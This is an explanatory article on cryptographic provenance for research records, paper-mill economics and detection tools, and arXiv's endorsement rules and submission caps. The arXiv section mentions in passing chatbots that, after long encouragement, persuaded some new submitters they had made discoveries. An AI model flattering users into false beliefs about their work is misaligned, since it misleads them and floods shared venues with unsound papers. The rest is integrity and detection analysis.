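# Cryptographic provenance for research records in an era of AI-generated science

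## What a hash and a signature can show about a research record

Cryptographic provenance records where a digital file came from and what happened to it afterwards, so that people can check the record without trusting the sender or the website. It uses hashes, digital signatures, timestamps and public logs, which engineers built for software downloads, web security and electronic documents. In research, the files are manuscripts, datasets, analysis code, images and referee reports. Interest has grown as such files have become easier to fake. In *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, the US Office of Research Integrity warns that new software can produce wholly AI-fabricated images indistinguishable from authentic data, and it presents signed provenance records as one defence.

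### How a paper enters the record

An author can upload a manuscript to a preprint server, a public archive such as arXiv or bioRxiv. Moderators check that the submission is on topic and looks like a research paper, but nobody referees it. Usually the author also sends the manuscript to a journal, where an editor asks two or three researchers to review it. If the editor accepts the paper, the publisher posts a final version with a permanent identifier, the DOI. Indexes such as PubMed and Scopus then list it, and other authors begin to find and cite it.

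A fabricated paper can get in at any of these steps. Preprint moderators seldom ask for raw data, reviewers mostly read the manuscript and trust that the experiment took place, and an index lists whatever the journal published. Sometimes the weak point is the editor, the reviewer or the publisher. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, collect cases in which a publisher changed an article after publication without posting a notice. They have found 163 affected articles, including 32 new ones in the latest update, 19 of which came from the publisher MDPI. In sixteen of the MDPI cases, the publisher had moved a paper out of a special issue whose editor was also one of the paper's authors. The moves lowered the share of such papers in the special issues, which the journals had reason to do because the Directory of Open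 Access Journals can delist a journal if that share exceeds a quarter. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction. In three more cases, a reviewer's name on a published report changed to "anonymous" after someone had linked the reviewer to a review mill, a group that produces formulaic referee reports. The true number of stealth corrections is surely higher, since a case comes to light only when somebody happens to compare two versions.

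Some of the abuse is organised. A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or low-quality papers and sells authorship of them. Publishers try to catch these papers with screening software. AI-agent spam consists of papers, reviews or comments that AI agents write and post with little or no human involvement, faster than people can read them. In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many identities to gain influence meant for many people, for example by running twenty reviewer accounts.

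### Hashes and content addresses

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the most familiar family of hash algorithms. SHA-256, one of these algorithms, pads the file to a whole number of 512-bit blocks and works through them in order, mixing each into a running value. The value left after the last block is the hash. It is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file.

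A hash is useful because nobody can feasibly find a file to match a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash. Changing even a single character of a file will almost certainly change its hash.

A hash depends on every byte of a file. Re-saving a PDF can change a hidden date in the file, and therefore its hash, even though the pages look the same. Some publishers stamp the download date on each copy, so two readers' copies of the same article can have different hashes. Anyone who wants to identify papers by hash first has to decide which file counts as the paper.

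A content address is a name computed from a record's contents, normally a hash. A DOI or a web address points to a place, and whoever runs the place can put a different file there. Aquarius and colleagues list three recent cases in which Elsevier silently replaced an image in a published article. Retractions followed, but only four to twelve months after somebody had noticed the change. With content addresses, the edited article would have had a new name, so a reader who had kept the old one could have seen that the file no longer matched it. Kornai (2026) applies the idea in *ClawXiv*, a proposed archive for papers that people and AI systems write together. Each identifier there covers a whole bundle of source files, figures and data, and changes if any file changes. A content address does not preserve the old version, which is lost if the publisher deletes it and nobody has saved a copy.

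### Signatures

To show who made a file, an author needs a digital signature, because a hash doesn't identify the maker. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes how signatures work. The author generates two linked keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key to publish. To sign a file, the author computes its hash (most of the approved algorithms work this way) and feeds the hash and the private key into the signing algorithm, which returns a string of bits, the signature. A reader who receives the file computes its hash again and runs a checking algorithm on the hash, the signature and the public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signature was made with a different private key. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check for a new file without the private key.

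A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular file, but not whose key it is. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, to use NIST's example. Usually, an organisation that both sides trust checks the person's identity and signs a certificate linking their name to the public key. Kornai relies on custom instead, and counts a paper as someone's work if it carries a valid signature under a key that the community treats as theirs. Either way, the reader depends on whoever linked the key to the person. A thief who copies the private key can also sign as its owner.

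Scholars consult papers for decades, and a signature may not stay secure that long. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 signature standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and it leaves replacements to later standards. An archive may therefore have to add newer signatures on top of the old ones.

### Timestamps, Merkle trees and transparency logs

A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed before a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a protocol in which the requester sends a time-stamping authority the file's hash, but not the file itself. The authority adds a serial number and the time from a reliable clock, signs the result and sends it back. The protocol forbids the authority to examine the hash except to check its length, and the timestamp omits the requester's identity.

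A researcher could use a timestamped hash to prove that an analysis plan was older than the data. But the same researcher could timestamp ten plans with different predictions and publish only the plan whose prediction came true. Each timestamp would be genuine, and readers would not know about the other nine plans.

A transparency log makes that harder. It is a public list to which the operator can add entries but in which it cannot silently change old ones. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a log for the certificates that identify websites, and note that the same mechanism could hold any kind of data. The log depends on a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into a single hash. Their worked example has seven entries, numbered here from 1 to 7:

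```
               root
             /      \
            k        l
          /   \     /  \
         g     h   i    j
        / \   / \  / \   |
       a   b c  d e   f  |
       |   | |  | |   |  |
       1   2 3  4 5   6  7
```

The letters a to f, and j, stand for the hashes of single entries. Each letter higher up is the hash of the two below it joined together, so that g comes from a and b, k comes from g and h, and the root comes from k and l. In symbols, where ‖ means "followed by":

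- hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first byte stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose a reader has entry 4 and the root, and wants to check whether the entry is in the log. The operator supplies three hashes: c, g and l. The reader hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the root, entry 4 is in the log. The number of hashes the operator must supply grows very slowly as the log gets longer, and about twenty are enough for a million entries.

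A similar proof shows that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had only three entries, when it was the hash of g and c. The operator now supplies c, d, g and l. The reader hashes g and c to rebuild the old root, then hashes c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, b and g would have changed, and no set of hashes could have produced both roots.

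An operator can still keep two lists and show them to different readers, with every proof correct for its own list. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat the log as a trusted party, and they leave the remedy outside their specification. Readers can detect the deception by comparing roots with one another.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the design beyond web certificates. They wrote it with software in mind but did not restrict it to software. An issuer signs a statement about an item. The log operator checks the statement against an admission policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the entry is there. Anyone with access to the log can review everything a given issuer has registered. The researcher with ten predictions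 would then have ten visible entries, if readers accept only logged plans and the researcher has only one key. Aquarius and colleagues ask publishers for a similar record, a public log of every change to a published article.

### One table altered, another invented

Take a small clinical trial with these results, which the author saves as a file:

| Group | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 120 | 81 |
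| Control | 120 | 62 |

The author computes the file's hash, a string of 64 characters shortened here to H1, then signs it and publishes the file with the signature. Later somebody changes 62 to 52, which widens the gap between the groups from about 16 percentage points to about 24. A reader who downloads the altered file computes a different hash, H2, and the signature check fails. The person who made the change could post H2 beside the file as if it were the original hash, which would fool a reader who had only the posted hash to check against, but they could not produce the author's signature on H2 without the author's private key.

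Now suppose that there was no trial and the author invented the patients. The author types 88 and 60 into the "Recovered" column, computes the hash, signs it with a properly certified key, obtains a timestamp and registers the signed file in a log. When a reader runs every check, the hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate names a real researcher, the timestamp is in order and the receipt proves that the entry is in the log. These results correctly show that the file is exactly the one the author signed, but they do not show that the trial took place.

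Testers got a Nikon camera to put a valid authenticity signature on an exact copy of an AI-generated picture, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature.

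### Integrity, origin, execution and truth

The two tables differ because "is this record genuine?" combines four questions: whether this is the same file (integrity), who signed it (origin), whether the reported work took place (execution), and whether the claim is correct (truth).

| Tool | Integrity | Origin | Execution | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or content address | Yes, if the reader got the hash from a trusted place | No | No | No |
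| Merkle tree | Yes, for each entry in a list | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes | Yes, if something reliable ties the key to a person | No | No |
| Timestamp | Yes, with a latest possible date for the file | No | No | No |
| Transparency log | Yes, with a history of what the log has accepted | Only through the signatures on its entries | No | No |

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the web standard for signed claims such as diplomas and licences, states that verification "does not imply evaluation of the truth of claims encoded in the credential". Readers still have to decide which issuers to believe, and about what. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature may still verify after the signed information has turned out to be unreliable.

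Even a "yes" in the table has limits. Integrity is checked one file at a time, so the check can miss a mismatch between the parts of a paper. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, describe a claim that someone rewords after approval, while the evidence and the approval still refer to the earlier wording. Every item in the record is authentic, but together they support a sentence that nobody approved. Proof of origin also doesn't show who did the work. A customer who buys authorship from a paper mill can sign the paper with a genuine key under their real name, and the signature will correctly identify them even though they did none of the work.

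Showing that work was carried out requires evidence from where it happened. An instrument can sign an image as it records it, and a program can leave a signed record that it ran and produced a certain number. Reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data, also helps because it catches calculation errors and numbers that never came out of the code. It would not catch the invented trial, because the made-up table gives the same percentages every time.

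A hash and a signature also cannot show that a finding is true. An honest team can run a careful study and still be misled by chance. When a treatment does nothing, a test at the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold will still give a significant result about one time in twenty. Replication tests the claim directly, using newly collected data or a new experiment. A new trial of the invented treatment would recruit actual patients, and if the treatment does nothing, the 23-point advantage would most likely disappear.

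Researchers who sign a false table take a risk. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but does hold them accountable. If the hospital named in the invented trial reports that it treated no such patients, the author cannot quietly replace the table, and cannot easily deny having signed it without claiming that somebody stole the key. That should worry a researcher with a job and a reputation to lose. A paper mill that makes a new key for each paper risks much less, as does one person running twenty reviewer accounts. Signatures therefore deter fraud more when it is hard to obtain a key that other people will trust.

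## Paper mills and the tools that detect them

Paper mills' customers need publications for a degree, a job or a promotion. They can sign the papers with their real names, so publishers mostly look for signs of mass production in the papers.

### What a mill sells

Paper mills usually sell places in a paper's list of authors. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements that seven businesses in seven countries posted on the messaging app Telegram or on their own websites. An advertisement typically gives the paper's topic, the target journal's standing and a price for each position. The median price was $788 for the first author and fell with each place down the list, to $420 for the fifth. A mill that sold all five places at the median prices would take in about $3,000 for the paper. Prices differ widely between countries, probably because customers' incomes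 do. One Indian business also sold places on textbooks and patents. The researchers did not pick the seven businesses systematically, so the medians are only a rough guide to the market.

Mills hold back details that would let outsiders identify a paper. International Publisher LLC, a Russian company, revealed the journal's name only after payment, according to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021). By March 2022 the company claimed on its website to have sold 5,961 author places. Anna Abalkina, one of the *BuyTheBy* researchers, puts its income from places offered between 2019 and 2021 at $6.5 million, according to a *Nature* investigation excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Authorship for sale* (2025). Outsiders seem to know little about the mills' finances, as estimates for the whole industry vary widely. Abalkina estimates that it takes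 hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of tens of millions in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

### Brokers and editors

The mill still has to get the paper published. It can submit the manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it, or it can pay somebody. One mill offered an editor $3,000 for every paper accepted.

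Other mills go through a broker, who has arrangements with particular journals. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used archived web pages to track one such broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which guaranteed publication in the journals it listed. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Many articles in these journals were off-topic, such as a study of roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care. Scopus indexed 39 of the journals that ARDA listed in 2020. It later removed 13 of them, or a third, compared with about one in 200 of all the journals it indexed. A removed journal is of little use to customers whose employers count only indexed papers. ARDA dropped a group of removed journals from its site in May 2021 and replaced them.

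Some journals name the editor who accepted each paper, so researchers could look for complicit editors. Richardson, Hong and colleagues checked whether each of 18,329 editors at PLOS ONE had accepted more papers that the journal later retracted than expected by chance, allowing for changes in the retraction rate over time. They did the same for papers criticised on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. They identified 45 suspicious editors, about 0.25 per cent of the total, who had handled 1.3 per cent of the journal's papers and 30 per cent of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. The statistics do not show that anyone paid these editors, and some may have been doing favours for one another.

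### How fast the output is growing

To estimate growth, the same team merged specialists' lists of suspected mill papers into one list of 32,786. The specialists had found most of the papers by looking for unexpected similarities between articles in different journals. The team counted the papers by year of publication, found that the number grew roughly exponentially, and calculated its doubling time. They compared this with the growth in retractions, in papers criticised on PubPeer and in the literature as a whole. The last column below shows how much each would grow in six years if its rate stayed the same.

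| Papers | Doubling time | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The first row is the least certain. A paper is listed only if somebody looks for it, and more people have been looking. Richardson, Hong and colleagues accept that fraud on this scale might always have existed and only recently come to light. They also think specialists have missed most mill papers, so the list is surely too short, however fast the number of mill papers is really growing.

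Journals have retracted only 29 per cent of the suspected papers that the team could trace in a large open index. A reader who relies on retraction notices would therefore miss about seven in ten of these papers.

### The traces that detectors look for

Some mills copy a published article and run it through software that replaces words with synonyms, which hides the copying from plagiarism checkers. The software can also garble technical terms. Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) gives the examples of "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Specialists call these tortured phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener, described in *Year after year*, searches the literature daily for about 4,000 of them and has flagged more than 12,000 articles. Hardly any researcher would choose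 to write "glucose bigotry" for "glucose intolerance", so a tortured phrase is good evidence that software rewrote the text. It is weaker evidence of fraud, since an honest author with a poor translation program might produce one too.

Duplicated images reveal mills that sell laboratory studies, because the same photograph of cells cannot be a genuine result of two different experiments. Richardson, Hong and colleagues used PubPeer reports of shared images to link papers that had an image in common, producing a network of 2,213 papers. The papers formed clusters, and those in the same cluster tended to come out at about the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill kept a bank of images and placed its papers in batches.

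Author lists can look odd as well, because people who buy places on the same paper have often never met. Some members of a genuine team usually share a laboratory or have published together. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) argues that a convincing mill paper needs a fabricated network of co-authors as well as fabricated content. Email addresses can also reveal a mill. Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, creates a new address for each submission, and Abalkina and Kleiner note in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges* that the address often belongs to a different country from the authors' institutions.

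Paper mills also sell citations and cite the papers they produce. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 articles in cancer journals, in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers.

Paper mills' advertisements are another source of evidence. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, gathered more than 4,000 titles and topics on sale in over 200 social media channels and matched them with 2,062 papers in 366 conference proceedings of IEEE, a large engineering society. At one conference, the matched papers made up nearly a quarter of the total. Mills try to avoid such matches by changing a paper's text after advertising it. When one Russian business discovered that researchers were watching its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from published articles.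 The researchers could still identify the fakes because each had a price of zero and a purchase button that did not work.

Formulaic studies of public datasets are harder to judge. Anyone can download a large health survey with hundreds of variables, pick one habit and one disease, test whether they go together, and write up the result from a template. At the 5 per cent significance threshold, testing 1,000 pairs with no real connection would still give about 50 significant results. These studies show up as a sudden rush of near-identical papers. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by the publishers' trade association, describes a publisher that noticed such a rush, drew up rules on how authors must validate their results, and began rejecting noncompliant papers before review. Such papers would pass most of the checks a provenance system can offer, because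 the dataset is genuine and anyone who reruns the analysis will get the reported number.

Publishers can catch duplicate submissions only by working together, since each journal receives only its own copy. *A community-driven boost for research integrity* describes a shared tool that compares manuscripts across publishing houses. The tool has to recognise texts that are similar but not identical, so publishers must share more than hashes of their manuscripts.

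### A classifier for the cancer literature

Many mills write from templates, keeping the sentences and changing the gene or the tumour. In a study published in the BMJ in January 2026, Scancar and colleagues trained a text classifier to recognise such papers. They fine-tuned BERT, a fairly small language model, on the labelled titles and abstracts of cancer papers. These were 2,202 retracted papers attributed to mills in the Retraction Watch database and 2,202 controls that the team presumed to be genuine. The classifier scores each sentence and averages the scores to classify the paper.

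The team first tested it on papers held back from training, then on new controls and a separate set of suspected mill papers that image specialists had listed.

| Test | Mill papers flagged | Controls flagged by mistake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4%) | 91% |
| Image specialists' list | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (1%) | 93% |

The classifier flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9 per cent. The flagged share rose from around 1 per cent in the early 2000s to over 15 per cent in the early 2020s. In the tenth of journals with the highest impact factors, it passed 10 per cent in 2022, so a prestigious journal offers less protection than many readers might assume.

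The flagged share includes papers flagged by mistake and omits mill papers that the classifier missed. If the error rates in the tests also hold for the wider literature, one can correct for both problems. The first test's rates then imply that about 7 per cent of cancer papers came from mills, and the second's imply about 10 per cent. Scancar and colleagues themselves calculate that, if the true share is 10 per cent, around 30 per cent of the flags are wrong.

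The error rates may well not hold for other papers, because the controls were unusual. To keep undetected mill papers out, the team drew a third of the training controls from Sweden, Finland and Norway, more than a quarter from highly cited Taiwanese work, and most of the rest from four elite journals. An honest paper from a provincial hospital might look more like a mill paper than like these controls. Only 101 of the 2,202 training controls came from Chinese institutions, but most of the mill papers did, so the classifier could have learned to recognise Chinese authors' English. It flagged 36 per cent of cancer papers from China and 2 per cent of those from the United States.

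Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but find some reassurance in the classifier's errors. Chinese first authors account for 90 per cent of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47 per cent of all the papers in the two tests, which suggests that it is not biased against them. This is weak evidence because only mill papers can be missed, while the 47 per cent also covers the controls, which made up half of the test papers and probably included few from China. Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers would then have been Chinese, and a classifier that missed papers at random would have produced much the same 90 per cent. A better measure of bias would be how often the classifier flags honest Chinese papers, but these controls are a poor basis for estimating it.

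### What publishers catch, and how many flags are right

STM runs the Integrity Hub, a shared platform that checks submissions with many detection tools. In January 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), an article on the STM report, put the volume at about 125,000 papers a month from more than 35 publishers, with roughly 1,000 suspected mill papers caught. STM (2026) has since reported 200,000 papers a month from more than 50 publishers, with still about 1,000 caught.

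So the Hub stops between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of the submissions it screens. Publishers estimate that about 2 per cent of submissions to most journals are fake, according to The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*. If that holds for the Hub, it catches at most a quarter to two-fifths of the mill papers it screens, and that assumes all 1,000 came from mills. STM does not give the number that did in its factsheet, and it concedes in its January report that false positives remain "an area for further development".

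False positives are a problem for any detector when most submissions are honest. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 submissions (2 per cent) come from mills, and that a hypothetical detector flags 90 per cent of mill papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of honest ones (its specificity). It would flag 180 mill papers and 490 honest ones.

| | From mills | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
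| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 180 of the 200 mill papers, but it also flags 490 honest ones. Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27 per cent. In symbols:

share of flags that are right = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

The share of flagged papers that really come from mills depends heavily on how common mill papers are. Some publishers report that up to one in seven of their submissions probably come from mills. At that rate, three in four of the papers that the same detector flags would be mill papers.

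A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If an editor runs the 670 flagged papers through another detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors err independently, 162 mill papers and about 25 genuine ones will be flagged again, so 87 per cent of the papers flagged twice will be from mills. But if both detectors react to awkward English, the second will flag many of the same genuine papers, and the editor will be more confident in the results though they are little more accurate. It makes more sense to follow a text classifier with a check on images or authors.

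### Whether language models erase the traces

Singer (2025) observes in *Confronting the inevitable* that text-generating AI is pushing the cost of producing one more fake paper toward zero, while peer review remains expensive. AI will probably also remove some of the traces that detectors rely on.

Searching for tortured phrases is the detection method most vulnerable to modern language models. A mill that paraphrases with one gets normal English, so the screener will mostly find older papers. Searching for templates is vulnerable too, since a model can word every abstract differently. The number of cancer papers flagged by Scancar and colleagues' classifier peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then fell slightly. New AI-written templates could explain the fall, but so could better defences at the journals or PubMed's delay in listing recent papers, and the data are not enough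 to separate these explanations.

Image generators also make searching for duplicates less effective, because a mill that can generate a new picture for each paper doesn't need to reuse pictures from a bank. Publishers have begun talking to the makers of the machines that produce Western blots, a standard type of protein image, about ways to verify results. Such verification would move the check from the picture to the instrument, where a cryptographic signature could be useful.

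Duplicate submissions may also become rarer, because a mill can send each journal a different manuscript if new ones cost almost nothing. Formulaic studies of public datasets are likely to multiply, but a surge of papers on one dataset is noticeable however well each is written. A mill could avoid creating such a surge by inventing its data. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that AI trained on open repositories can generate datasets that meet the expected statistical standards without corresponding to any experiment.

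The traces of the business itself should last longer. A mill must still find customers, and a language model cannot give strangers a history of working together. *Identifying Fabricated Networks* argues that a mill could hide this lack of history only through elaborate social engineering or by paying established academics so much that it might price itself out of the market. A mill could perhaps put the same customers together on paper after paper until they resembled a team, but that would make authorship places harder to sell.

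However, a researcher who can get a fabricated paper from a chatbot doesn't need a mill, so these network checks would find no strangers, advertisement or broker. The paper might contain invented references, which *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it* (Eggleton, 2026) describes as a growing problem with language models. An editor can look up the references, but the author can do the same before submitting and replace any that don't exist.

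### What a false flag costs

The 490 honest papers flagged in the example may be spread unevenly among authors. Suppose that half of the honest submissions come from people writing in a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 8 per cent of theirs and 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 392 papers from the first group and 98 from the second. The total is still 490 and the specificity is still 95 per cent, so a publisher that looked only at the overall figure would not notice that honest papers by second-language writers were four times as likely to be flagged.

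Three journals are testing Scancar and colleagues' classifier. A person always makes the final decision and needs serious evidence beyond the classifier's flag to reject a paper. But the journals do not tell authors about the flag, because mills might learn to avoid detection, so an honest author has no chance to explain. If a journal opens an investigation, a complicated case can take months or years, according to STM, which may be too long for a researcher who needs one more paper before a contract runs out. Public accusations can also hurt people who are later cleared.

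Second-language writers have the most reason to use language models to correct their English, and doing so could spare them some suspicion. They would lose that benefit if journals began to treat AI-polished prose as a sign of fraud. An editor with doubts can ask for the raw data, the original images or the ethics approval, which an honest author should be able to supply regardless of their English.

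## arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, the largest preprint server, opened in 1991 and holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, mainly in computer science, physics and mathematics. Its moderators are volunteers with limited time. Since late 2025, as AI has made papers easier to write, arXiv has put limits on what people may submit, who may submit, and how much.

### The restriction on surveys and position papers

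On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept survey articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. A language model can easily write a survey because surveys need no experiments. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many surveys were "little more than annotated bibliographies", but arXiv gave no figures.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, sampled up to 500 papers a month from each of four fields, for a total of 124,461 papers posted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and others, using only the title and abstract, as arXiv's own first filter does. Two detectors then estimated how much of each group AI had written. Alpha bases its estimate on how often a whole group of papers uses certain adjectives, while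 Pangram, a commercial tool, classifies each text separately.

Nobody knows which recent papers AI wrote, so the researchers tested the detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all older than ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha attributed 13.1 per cent of the reviews and 1.9 per cent of the other papers to AI, when the true shares were presumably close to zero. The researchers used these error rates to correct Alpha's later estimates with a standard formula:

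true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If Alpha caught every AI-written review, for instance, a measured share of 30 per cent would mean a true share of (0.30 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 19 per cent. These are the estimates for computer science:

| Papers | Detector | AI-written, 2023 | AI-written, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Alpha, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% |
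| Reviews | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Others | Alpha, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Others | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

arXiv was therefore right that AI had written a larger share of the reviews. But there were only about 12,000 reviews in computer science in 2025, compared with 141,000 other papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI wrote 4,783 of the reviews and 26,801 of the others. (Multiplying the rounded totals by Pangram's rates gives higher numbers, about 5,200 and 32,900, but a similar ratio.) Even a ban on every review would have left about 85 per cent of the AI-written papers in place, and it would have shut out some 7,000 reviews that people wrote themselves. It would also have hit some subjects much harder than others. Reviews make up 49 per cent of the papers in the Computers and Society category and 2 per cent of those in Computer Vision.

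The estimates probably overstate how many papers AI wrote from start to finish. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58 per cent of the full texts. The detectors also cannot distinguish a worthless paper from a good one whose author used AI to improve the English.

The study covers only papers that arXiv posted, because the researchers could not get data on rejected ones. If moderators were already turning away many AI-written surveys, the restriction saved them more work than these figures show. Submissions still grew, from a record 26,000 in September 2025, the month before the restriction, to over 40,000 a year later.

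### Endorsement for new authors

The research institute Data & Society reported that the 2025 surge in submissions came mainly from new submitters, and that arXiv's rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023. Some of the new submitters were padding their CVs, while others believed, after long encouragement from a chatbot, that they had made a discovery.

Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution to submit to arXiv. Since 21 January, according to Jones (2026), first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. *Math Endorsement* explains that in mathematics, arXiv may automatically endorse people who have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

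According to *How do I become an endorser?*, an author typically needs between two and five papers that arXiv posted between three months and five years ago to become an endorser. The newcomer sends the endorser a code to enter on a form. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the work suits the subject. It does not ask them to read the paper in detail or confirm that it is correct. One endorsement is enough for a subject area. arXiv can later revoke it, and can stop someone from endorsing others.

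arXiv's endorsement requirement is a form of vouching. It probably deters people who know nobody in the field, but it does little to control what people submit once they are endorsed. A newcomer whose papers pass moderation could also qualify to endorse others within about six months.

In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Examples of unchecked output include nonexistent references and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold for a ban at "incontrovertible evidence". Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Authors can also avoid the ban by deleting the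 evidence before submitting.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month across all subjects. It also kept its cap of three active submissions at any time, which had been in place since 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because they also take up moderators' time. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors.

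*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the submission limit. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI has removed that practical limit, and arXiv wants time to improve its moderation tools and work out what to expect of authors who use AI. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

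| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled over about eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in the next two years. They grew by 55 per cent in the second of those years.

arXiv has also described what the extra papers are like. Gault (2026) reports its complaints about thin papers of narrow scope, "salami" papers that divide one study among several articles, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors who send in many poor papers. Other people's papers, Dietterich said, can wait days or weeks as a result.

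Monthly submissions to arXiv rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, roughly the average monthly increase over the previous year. There is no sign yet of a slowdown, though one month is too short to judge by, and the total might have been higher without the limit.

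### Who can get round the limit

The limit restricts how much of moderators' time each author can take up, regardless of quality. A major result and a chatbot's rehash of old work each count as one of an author's two allowed submissions. The limit's advantage over the detectors that journals use is that arXiv doesn't have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text and cannot penalise anyone for their English.

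The limit saves moderators more time when a few people send many papers each. If 980 people submit one paper each in a month and another 20 submit fifteen each, the moderators receive 1,280 papers. Limiting everyone to two would reduce the total to 1,020, or by about a fifth. But if the extra papers come from thousands of newcomers who send one or two each, the limit makes no difference. At two papers each, at least 21,076 accounts must have submitted in October, so arXiv can be overwhelmed even when everyone obeys the rule.

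The limit also works only if each person has one account. *Author Registration* sets out that rule and warns that people who misrepresent their identity or affiliation risk permanent suspension. It is hard to tell how many people are behind a website's accounts, but the endorsement rule helps because an invented author would have to persuade a real one to vouch for them.

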